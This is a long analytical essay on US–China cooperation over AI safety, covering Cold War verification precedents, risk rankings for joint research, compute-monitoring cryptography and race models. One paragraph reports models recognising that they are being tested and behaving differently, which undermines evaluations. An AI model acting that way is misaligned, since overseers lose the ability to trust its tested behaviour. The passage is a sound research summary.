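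A fairer standard would be based on how much a model adds to what attackers can already get elsewhere. Developers could leave the most dangerous biology out of the training data, which is harder for users to undo than training a model to refuse. The standard would also have to allow defensive work, such as Hugging Face's use of an open Chinese model during the July break-in.

China may remove part of the dispute itself by keeping its most capable models closed. MacCarthy wrote in July that it was moving in that direction, although Moonshot still released Kimi K3.1 Pro openly in November. Closed Chinese models would be harder for terrorists to misuse but also harder for Americans to inspect.

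If the two governments did agree on a standard, they would learn most about each other's motives from the first result that was inconvenient for one of them. The United States could admit a Chinese model that passed, at the expense of American companies, and China could hold back a popular model that failed. A government using safety as an excuse would be much less willing to take such a step than to join a working group.

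## Joint safety research, testing and verification methods

A common standard for testing AI models needs tests that both the United States and China trust, and people usually trust a method more easily if they helped develop it. American and Chinese researchers already write papers together on AI safety. Their governments cooperate much less, partly because a rival can learn about more than safety from joint technical work. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem with nuclear weapons, and their attempts to solve it had very different results.

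### Technical work between enemies

In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, the coded locks on its nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) takes this example from a 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Both countries would be safer if nobody could fire a Soviet warhead without permission, and the first locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the warheads worked. Soviet engineers still had to build their own. Later locks were more sophisticated and were built deeper into the weapon, which made them harder to share. In the 1990s the United States reportedly turned down a Chinese request for similar help.

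Governments find technical cooperation much harder when it means admitting the other side's inspectors. In 1962 the superpowers were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The United States wanted the right to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. Its negotiator, Arthur Dean, explained the number of inspections it wanted in a letter preserved as *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963). Soviet scientists said there were no more than 60 unidentified tremors a year on their territory. The Americans wanted to inspect one in five, which meant 12 inspections a year, or 20 if there were as many as 100 tremors. Better instruments later allowed Dean to suggest eight to ten.

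The Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, offered two or three inspections. Moscow's stated objection was espionage, and in 1961 it had said that the West wanted inspections only to send in "NATO spies", according to Time's *world test ban chronology*. Dean suggested dividing the country into earthquake zones and quiet ones, so that few inspectors would need to visit the Soviet heartland, but Kuznetsov was not interested. Kuznetsov later told the Geneva disarmament conference that Dean had accepted three inspections, which Dean denied. By February 1963 the Americans had lowered their demand to seven.

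Neither three nor seven inspections would have made cheating impossible. If five of the 60 unidentified tremors were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, they would reach at least one of the tests 23% of the time with three inspections and 47% with seven. They could improve on this by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Dean also argued against a small number because no government would want to use its last inspection and have none left for the rest of the year, so an allowance of two or three would be smaller in practice.

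The evidence could not settle which risk was acceptable. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could live with. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* reports that American officials disagreed among themselves about how many inspections they needed. According to the State Department, Nikita Khrushchev withdrew the offer of two or three inspections in July 1963, and the treaty signed that summer did not cover underground tests.

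Scientists from both blocs continued to work on the problem through an international Group of Scientific Experts, which began meeting in Geneva in 1976. The group designed a worldwide system for exchanging earthquake data and ran several large trials of it. Daley credits the group with ideas that negotiators later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The United States signed the treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it three years later despite the two decades of joint scientific work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

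### The experiment of 1988

A later project did help to get a treaty ratified. In 1974 the two superpowers had agreed not to test weapons larger than 150 kilotons underground. Both had observed the limit since 1977, but neither had ratified the treaty. Many Americans thought distant seismometers were too inaccurate to show whether a Soviet test had stayed under the limit, a problem discussed in the *Science* article *Test ban compliance*.

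The Americans preferred to measure underground nuclear tests with a technique called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole near the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads through the rock. A larger explosion sends out a faster shock wave, so the speed of the crushing shows its size. The Soviets preferred seismic measurements, which didn't require foreigners to work beside their bombs. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try both, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

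Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on September 14. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how the governments brought in senior specialists from their own weapons laboratories to design this Joint Verification Experiment. These specialists were the most likely to notice a trick and had the most secrets to protect. Each side gave the other access to a test site and data on its testing, but kept the design of its weapons secret. The treaty rules that followed let the host fit a device to the measuring cables so they wouldn't pick up other signals from the bomb.

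The United States ratified the treaty in December 1990, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) write in *The Politics of Verification* that the wider negotiations changed attitudes about whether the Soviet Union was complying. The experiment is probably the clearest Cold War case of joint technical work making a harder agreement possible. But Gorbachev was in power by then, both governments wanted to settle the dispute, and ratification did not require either side to give up anything it was still doing. A joint experiment in 1963 might have narrowed the argument about seismometers, but Khrushchev would still have had to let inspectors in.

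The two sides could also measure the nuclear test yields they disagreed about, using the same unit, the kiloton, in Nevada and Kazakhstan. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that nuclear verification depended on physical measurements that experts on both sides could check for themselves, and that nothing comparable yet exists for AI. American and Chinese testers might find that a model gets the same score on a biology exam and still disagree about how dangerous it is.

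### Four risks of working together

Bucknall and colleagues make the most systematic attempt to identify which technical work on AI safety rivals could share. They divide cooperation into coordination and collaboration. Coordination means acknowledging a shared view or pursuing the same goal separately, as when 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement on AI in Seoul in 2024. Collaboration means doing the work together, as when the American and British AI safety institutes tested an OpenAI model. Coordination usually exposes less to the other side, because each party works on its own systems.

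They then describe four risks:

- **Advancing capabilities everywhere.** Safety work can also make AI more powerful. For example, developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the chatbots both better behaved and more useful.
- **Advancing the rival's capabilities.** The country in the lead may teach its rival more than it learns.
- **Exposing secrets.** Researchers who want to estimate how well an AI system could attack a power grid need to know how the grid is protected.
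- **Giving openings for harm.** A partner could hide a backdoor in shared software or misuse shared computers.

Universities already check foreign partners against sanctions lists and export rules, but few of these checks cover issues specific to AI safety. Bucknall and colleagues apply their four risks to four areas of research. The last column of the table summarizes their main concern about each area.

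| | Advances capabilities everywhere | Advances the rival's | Exposes secrets | Gives openings for harm | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification methods** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | A hidden flaw that lets one side fake compliance |
| **Shared protocols** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Rules written to favour one side |
| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Shared computers used for other purposes |
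| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate | Tests that show how to bring out dangerous abilities |

Protocols are written procedures, such as a definition of an AI incident or a rule about when a model is too risky to release. They are the easiest area for cooperation because they mostly record what both sides already know. The two sides can write one without giving each other access to any AI system.

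Verification methods come next because they check a claim that someone has already made, rather than reveal something new. For example, a method could confirm or refute a developer's claim that it trained a model on a particular collection of text, which is a different task from discovering what text it used. Other examples are audits whose results outsiders can confirm, watermarks that identify AI-made content, and checks on how much computing a developer has used. A dishonest partner might build a flaw into a verification method so that it could cheat later. To make this harder, Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying people to find flaws.

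Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A cluster of chips bought for safety research could also train a military model, although partners who share it have a better chance of noticing. Large joint facilities can also be slow to build. ITER, an international fusion project that includes the United States, China and Russia, is nine years behind schedule.

Bucknall and colleagues assess only the risks of cooperating and leave the benefits to later work, so a diplomat cannot use their ranking alone to choose the most worthwhile project. If a glossary had a benefit of 1 and a risk of 0.1, and a joint method for testing dangerous models had a benefit of 5 and a risk of 2, the glossary would be safer but the testing method would have the greater net benefit. The ratings are also the researchers' own judgements, and none is worse than "moderate".

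### Problems within each area

The rating for evaluations seems right where the tests concern weapons. A tester has to find the best performance a model can reach, because an attacker will try hard to get it, and the techniques that bring out this performance work for anyone. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to think step by step made it much better at many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A detailed test can also serve as a target. A government that wanted a model to help design a pathogen could use a biology test to measure its progress.

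Other evaluations are much less sensitive. Experts could compare methods for measuring bias or false statements without revealing anything about weapons. They could also share the software that runs tests, as the British AI safety institute does with Inspect, while keeping their most sensitive questions private. Bucknall and colleagues recognise this, and don't advise rivals to avoid evaluations altogether. But they rate verification methods as low-risk partly on the assumption that partners will leave out the parts that could improve a model. If partners were equally careful in choosing evaluations, the difference in risk between the two areas would shrink.

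Models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, which is also a new problem for testers in both countries. The Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), cites tests of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 in which the model remarked so often that it was being tested that the testers could not treat its good behaviour as reliable evidence. Work on making tests harder to recognise would help both American and Chinese testers and would reveal nothing about weapons, but a dishonest developer might train a model on the new tests until it passed.

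Protocols may be more contested than their perfect row in the table suggests. World Trade Organization rules encourage countries to use international standards instead of their own, so that countries don't favour domestic companies. Bucknall and colleagues report that Chinese companies have used the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, to promote standards that suit them, and that China can then cite the trade rules to justify imposing those standards on foreign companies. The researchers consider such cases exceptional and think that the most important standards bodies still work well.

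How contested a protocol is depends largely on what it decides. Nobody makes money from a glossary's definition of "AI agent", but American and Chinese companies would both lobby over a protocol that determines which models they may sell, and each government would have reason to suspect the other's experts.

### Checking how much computing a rival uses

Monitoring the computing used to train AI models is the verification problem that would be most useful for governments to solve, and one of the hardest to solve safely. Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, examines an agreement in which the United States and China would announce any training run above a certain size before it began. They could still train models of any size, so the agreement resembles advance notice of a missile launch more than a limit on missiles. Both might want such notice if they feared surprise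 and thought any lead would be temporary, but a government that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival.

The amount of computing in a training run, C, is roughly:

C = N × s × u × t

N is the number of chips, s is the number of operations each chip can perform per second, u is the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and t is the length of the run in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

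A monitor needs some information about all four quantities to check the total, but that information is also useful to a rival. N shows how much computing the country can mobilise, the share u shows how good the developer's engineers are, and t helps predict when the next model will be ready. The same building may house work for an intelligence agency. This is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security.

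Better technology does not necessarily remove the trade-off. Daley points out that AI tools that can spot a forbidden training run can also draw other conclusions from the same data. A monitor could combine a country's reports with satellite photographs, electricity use and job advertisements to work out a laboratory's plans. It could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better tools, so the inspected country has to worry about what its data might later reveal.

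Daley thinks these problems can make each other worse. A government that fears spying allows less access, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country then demand stricter checks, which increases the fear of spying. Something like this happened in the test-ban talks, where opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. The danger was real, but its size depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and engineering, and opponents could choose the most alarming ones.

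A verification tool that needs more data from the inspected country makes this cycle worse, but one that works from outside the country may ease it, as satellites did for missiles. If American intelligence agencies can already estimate the size of a Chinese data centre from its power supply, China gives up little by confirming its size.

### Proof without the records

Cryptography might allow a developer to prove that it had stayed below a limit without handing over its records. In outline, it could work like this:

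1. Each chip keeps a record of its work and signs it with a secret digital key, so that nobody can forge the record later.
2. The developer keeps the records but sends the monitors a short "fingerprint" of them. Changing even one entry would produce a different fingerprint.
3. The developer then calculates a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The statement here is that the computing in the fingerprinted records adds up to less than the limit.
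4. The monitors check the proof against the fingerprint. They learn that the total is below the limit, but not which models the developer trained or how.

The proof covers only the chips that keep such records. A government could run a secret cluster of unregistered chips, so monitors would still need to count chips and track their sales. Someone might also tamper with a registered chip or steal its key. American companies design most of the best chips, so Chinese officials would have reason to wonder whether the US government had a copy of the keys. Americans would have the same doubt about chips made in China.

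Even simple answers reveal a lot if there are enough of them. A rival would learn very little from one yes-or-no answer a year about a whole country, but weekly answers from each of 20 data centres, more than 1,000 a year, could show when every site was busy. Daley therefore wants monitoring to have "filterability". It should separate proof of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured such leaks in six limited tasks, but Daley considers it unproven that any system could withstand a hostile state. Bengio and colleagues list hardware of this kind as a research priority, which suggests that nobody can rely on it yet.

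The limit would need regular revision. If the computing needed to reach the same result halved each year, then after three years developers could build a model the limit was meant to cover with an eighth of the computing. A limit on training computing would also not cover improvements that come from using more computing to answer a question. To give any warning, a verification system would have to detect an undeclared training run before the developer had finished and copied the model.

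### What researchers do together

American and Chinese researchers have continued to cooperate while relations between their governments have been poor. They write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, and it was still first in 2022, when the data used by Bucknall and colleagues ended. But most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-authors, so there is fairly little of this collaboration overall.

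Senior scientists from China and Western countries have met five times since October 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, according to Yaqi Li's essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026). In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. At a later meeting in Venice, they recommended joint research on verification.

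The Singapore Consensus has broader participation. Singapore's government hosted the first meeting in 2025, and 88 people from 11 countries signed the result. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 version, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The contributors agreed that governments and companies could often share research on managing risks without losing much competitive advantage, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about air safety. The areas they considered suitable included some verification methods, standards for managing risk, and evaluations.

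This agreement is less independent than it looks. The 2026 consensus cites Bucknall and colleagues in support of its list, even though they rank evaluations among the harder areas. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, helped write both documents and attends the dialogues. Two of Bucknall's other co-authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues. These people are well informed but already favoured cooperation, so their agreement is weak evidence of what a sceptical official in either capital would accept.

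The dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University has produced something more modest, a published glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The glossary doesn't force either country to change its definitions, but an official who used it would at least know when the other side meant something different. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, count 14 rounds of the dialogue since 2019.

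Li gives three reasons why such contacts survived when official cooperation on climate change did not. Researchers in both countries face the same technical problems, no international body assesses AI risks for them, and many already know each other from earlier jobs. Private foundations also pay for much of the work, so a change of president doesn't end it. The number of meetings doesn't show that they have led anyone to build a safer model.

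### What the governments do

Governments use this research less than the researchers would like. Li argues that in Washington the people who attend these meetings rarely mix with the security specialists who advise Congress. There is no procedure for passing the glossary to the American agency that writes technical standards. Chinese institutes are closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home, but American colleagues can't always tell whether a Chinese expert is giving a personal or an official view. The list of contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus has the same imbalance. It includes staff of a think tank attached to China's industry ministry and of public bodies in Britain, Japan and South Korea, but it names no American government agency.

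Li suggests appointing people to carry research results to the standards agencies, hiring more participants into government, and holding regular briefings. Appointing people to carry results would cost very little. It would also let the two governments separately adopt the same definition or test without a treaty, which is coordination in Bucknall's sense.

Officials could take up this research more directly through the new official dialogue. Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, and Xiao and colleagues want joint discussions of evaluation and safety testing. The governments have picked one of the harder areas in Bucknall's ranking. But comparing written procedures is closer to work on protocols, and officials could do it without showing each other sensitive test questions.

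A good next step would be for both governments to test the same open-weight model separately and compare results. They might well disagree. CAISI, the American testing centre, and DeepSeek disagreed about how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best American models. If officials could explain such a disagreement, they would understand each other's methods much better than from reading the procedures.

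The two countries could try something similar with computing. Each could train a small public model on a few hundred chips and let the other estimate how much computing it had used, while the first country's specialists checked what else the measurements revealed. This would be a modest version of the 1988 experiment, with no secrets at stake. Neither government has announced a joint test of this general kind. Daley wants such tests to begin in short rounds, through unofficial groups if necessary, because AI is changing too quickly for another 20-year study.

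## How competition undoes small steps

Between September and November 2026, the United States accused six Chinese companies of copying its AI models and tightened its controls on chips, and China twice threatened countermeasures. In the same three months, the two governments agreed to hold official AI talks. The case for starting small needs cooperation to grow faster than competition removes the basis for it. Competition can undo a small agreement in at least five ways:

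- Each side fears that the other is arming, and reads its proposals in that light.
- One side hopes for a lead so large that it will no longer need the other's cooperation.
- A quarrel about something else stops the talks.
- Politicians and companies at home punish compromise.
- The technology changes until the agreement no longer covers what matters.

### Fear that the rival is arming

Governments often arm out of fear and frighten their rivals by doing so, which scholars call the security dilemma. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that AI is harder to judge than planes or missiles. AI systems are difficult to count and tests of their abilities are imprecise, so two governments can look at the same models and disagree about who is ahead.

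The chip trade has some features of a security dilemma. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times. To Beijing, the controls that protect that lead look like an attempt to hold China back. Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence, but Bessent says they have ordered few because they are trying to build their own. A buyer that expects the seller to cut it off has good reason to accept worse chips. Similarly, *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026) cites a July report that a Boeing aircraft deal was "falling apart" because China feared depending on support that Washington could later restrict.

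This fear affects how officials read even modest proposals. The state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technological rise, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. American governments have often cited national security when blacklisting Chinese companies, so a Chinese official might suspect that an offer to compare safety tests was meant to find grounds for blacklisting another company.

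But an arms race doesn't rule out small agreements. The superpowers signed the hotline agreement in 1963 and the Stockholm agreement in 1986, even though the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew roughly tenfold in between. The race probably made the agreements seem more necessary. By the 1970s, however, neither superpower could expect to win a nuclear war, because each could destroy the other even after being struck first. Donald Trump thinks AI is different. "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win," he said in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026).

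### The prize of a decisive lead

Rivals can cooperate without trust if each expects to lose more later by cheating than it would gain now. Suppose two states play the same game over and over. In each round, both get R = 3 if they cooperate and P = 1 if neither does, and a state that exploits its rival gets T = 5. Each cooperates until the other cheats, then refuses for ever. Let w be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one. Cooperating for ever is worth R/(1 − w), and cheating now is worth T + wP/(1 − w), so cooperation holds if:

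w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these numbers, w must be at least 0.5. A state with a weight of 0.9 gets 30 from cooperating and 14 from cheating, so it has no reason to cheat.

If each round carries a 50% chance that one side wins for good and the game ends, the weight on the next round falls from 0.9 to 0.45, because that round may never come. Cooperating is then worth about 5.5 and cheating about 5.8. Both states would cheat, even though neither has become more hostile and the payoffs within each round have not changed.

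This version assumes that cheating doesn't affect who wins. If cheating raised a state's chance of winning a prize worth 100 by five percentage points, T would rise from 5 to 10, and w would have to be at least 0.78. Cooperation would then break down if the game had even about a 14% chance of ending each round.

Faster detection helps a lot, because a round lasts as long as it takes to notice cheating and respond. If the 50% chance applies to a whole year but each side can catch the other within a month, the chance per round is below 6% and the weight is about 0.94, so cooperation is safe again in the simpler version of the game.

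The hope of a decisive lead threatens small agreements much less than large ones, such as a limit on training frontier models. A state that broke its promise to answer a hotline might get 3.2 instead of 5, so cooperation would require a w of only 0.09. But that hope could still stop the hotline from leading to anything more ambitious.

### What racing does to safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, with a decisive prize for the winner. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.

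A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by dropping to just under s − Δ. The follower then gets about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile if es is greater than Δ. The safest level the leader can choose without inviting this is:

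s = Δ / e

The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

| Size of the lead | Low enmity (e = 0.2) | Medium enmity (e = 0.5) | Full enmity (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

The formula gives some support to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that the United States should build a large lead so that it could use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be safe, and that China might go to war before the United States reached superintelligence. The model gives another reason for caution, because doubling the lead makes the world no safer if the effort also doubles enmity. Halving enmity does as much for safety as doubling the lead.

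The model's most surprising result is that knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the average lead is one third, and the chance of disaster rises to about 67%. Teams that discover they are nearly level drop almost all their precautions, and this outweighs the extra care taken by leaders who discover they are far ahead.

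That complicates the case for confidence-building measures, since many of them consist of sharing information. But the model makes strong assumptions: the teams race only once, the winner decides the future, and the teams can't make agreements. It also assumes that every team knows exactly how risky its own system is, which no AI developer does.

Robert Trager and co-authors have since changed some of these assumptions. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Trager let a lead improve a team's chances without guaranteeing victory. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a big difference to the outcome. In their model, teams that learn they are far apart compete less, while teams that learn they are close cut corners. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is, so sharing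 information can either reduce or increase the danger.

The United States and China already know that they are fairly close in AI, because independent testers publish estimates of the gap. A confidence-building measure that only confirmed this would change little. Most of the measures proposed for AI would instead reveal how a country tests its models or what has gone wrong with them. Armstrong and colleagues' result doesn't cover this kind of safety information.

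A 2022 model by Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues raises a different problem, which applies to joint safety research. When research makes safety easier to achieve, developers may use the gain to go faster. Safety then improves less than the research would have allowed, and in some conditions overall risk rises.

### When another quarrel stops the talks

On July 17, 2024, China's foreign ministry announced that it had suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States, and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. Making progress on one matter depend on another in this way is called issue linkage. The two sides had met for the talks only once, the previous November, and American officials said they were still waiting for a serious answer to their proposals.

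China gave up little by suspending these nuclear talks, because the United States had wanted them more. A government that wants to show displeasure will look for something to suspend that its rival values more. Small measures are therefore convenient targets, particularly if one side has publicly called them a priority. But China was selective about what it suspended. Four months after the suspension, Xi Jinping agreed with Joe Biden in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

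Linkage can also produce agreements. In the summer of 2015, American officials let it be known that they were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had profited from hacking. That September, during a visit to Washington, Xi agreed with Barack Obama that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to help its own companies. The accord did not cover spying for national security.

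FireEye, an American security company, counted 262 successful intrusions by suspected Chinese groups between early 2013 and mid-2016. The number active in a single month fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord. The United States had just charged five Chinese officers with hacking, and Xi was asserting more control over the armed forces. Some hackers may also have become harder to detect. The accord probably contributed to the decline, but it's unclear from these figures how much.

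In November 2018, a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China was breaking the accord. By then the two countries were in a trade war. The threat of economic punishment had helped produce the accord, and once the United States had imposed tariffs anyway, China had less to lose by ignoring it.

So far in 2026, linkage has been more of a threat than a reality. *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused groups based mainly in China of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models. He made the accusation in April, three weeks before Trump visited Beijing. On September 8, the NSA and two other American agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal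 US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying.

The agencies were describing distillation. China's commerce ministry called it a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). On the same day, China's foreign ministry called for more cooperation on AI (AP, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026). The two governments agreed to their AI dialogue less than three weeks later.

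A harder test came on November 16, when the US Commerce Department announced that suppliers would need a licence to sell advanced chips to any data centre that provides a Chinese company with large amounts of computing power. The limit equals about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on November 19. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day.

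China had a lot to lose. A Washington think tank had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of the country's advanced computing by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). The rule also strained an unwritten bargain in which the United States held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals. China had suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and could restore the ban by letting the suspension expire on November 27, the same day the two governments had planned an AI session.

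China's commerce ministry again threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Xi still met Trump, and Bessent afterward described an understanding on human control of military decisions. Neither government has said whether the chip rule affected the AI session.

Many people want the two governments to keep AI safety apart from trade. The column in The Korea Times argues that nobody should exchange tariff cuts or chips for promises about dangers that threaten everyone. The record of 2026 suggests that the two issues can be kept apart, at least while both presidents want their summits to go well. But the US Treasury leads the AI talks and, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), also directed the drafting of the chip rule, so Chinese negotiators can hardly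 treat the two as unconnected.

Trump also links issues. He has called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip", and in September the White House had still not approved a package worth more than $14 billion, according to Harding.

### Pressure at home

A leader who compromises with a rival gives critics a specific concession to attack, while the benefit may be an accident that never happens. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the chip rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. The House had already passed a bill on remote access in January. Harding, writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, urged Trump to reject any agreement that weakened chip controls. Harding also advised officials to be sceptical of safety rules that nobody can enforce or verify, which would include most of the small steps proposed for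 AI.

Domestic events can also change policy at an awkward time for diplomacy. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thinks the chip rule was a response to a scandal at Nvidia, according to VOA. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before over an affair with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China rejects the report. Huang's resignation removed the best-known opponent of chip controls days before the summit.

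Xi also has critics to consider. Brian Wong, an assistant professor at the University of Hong Kong quoted by The Business Times, said the rule put pressure on Beijing to show that nobody could bully it into submission. In July, the Chinese columnist Chen Xia predicted that the talks would produce only "toothless" clauses and said Trump wanted the talks mainly for the November midterm elections, Asia Times reported. The dialogue has formally continued since the elections.

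*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how American officials and AI companies cite China when they argue against regulation. OpenAI told the US government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the US by 2030. A company that depends on the rivalry to argue against regulation has little reason to welcome signs that China is cooperating.

Some of this pressure would exist without China. The column in The Korea Times argues that American AI companies blame China for a race in which they mostly chase each other. Chinese developers also compete with each other, and those that rely on investors may need to release products quickly to show growth. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, whichever country they come from. Each government could therefore make its own companies more careful without waiting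 for the other. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers published any safety results with a release in the past year, according to Concordia AI, a research group cited in the column.

### Technology that outruns agreements

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missiles, but the agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States had already begun fitting several warheads to each missile, and the Soviet Union soon followed. Both arsenals grew considerably without either government breaking the agreement.

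AI changes faster than missiles did, and it can be hard to say what a rule should cover. The United States began to ban sales of its best AI chips to China in October 2022. Chinese companies then rented the same chips in other countries, and a general rule covering this took four years. In between, the Biden administration wrote a worldwide system of chip licences, which the November rule formally cancelled. One government needed four years to close a gap in its own rules, so two rivals would probably need longer to close one in a shared agreement.

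Rules on models have the same problem. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Fable and Mythos models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department lifted the requirement for Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

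Hoefer (2026) explains in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* why this fitted the law so badly. Export controls cover transfers of identifiable things, such as machines or files. A model that answers questions over the internet stays on its servers, so it is unclear whether the export is the model, the answer or the ability. The two governments would face the same question if they tried to agree on limits for sharing models.

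Technical change also undermines the calculations behind an agreement. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A country that likes an agreement when it has a comfortable lead may think it foolish a year later.

Small measures should suffer less from this than treaties, and careful wording can help them last. The 1972 naval agreement has outlived many of the ships it first applied to because its rules concern how close ships come and what they do to each other. An AI warning channel could similarly last if its rules referred to harm in the other country instead of a type of model.

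### Is China racing at all?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and China doesn't obviously talk or act as if it were racing, at least in public. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors may believe it, and others may be exaggerating. Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States has loosened its chip controls several times, which a government set on winning at any cost would be unlikely to do.

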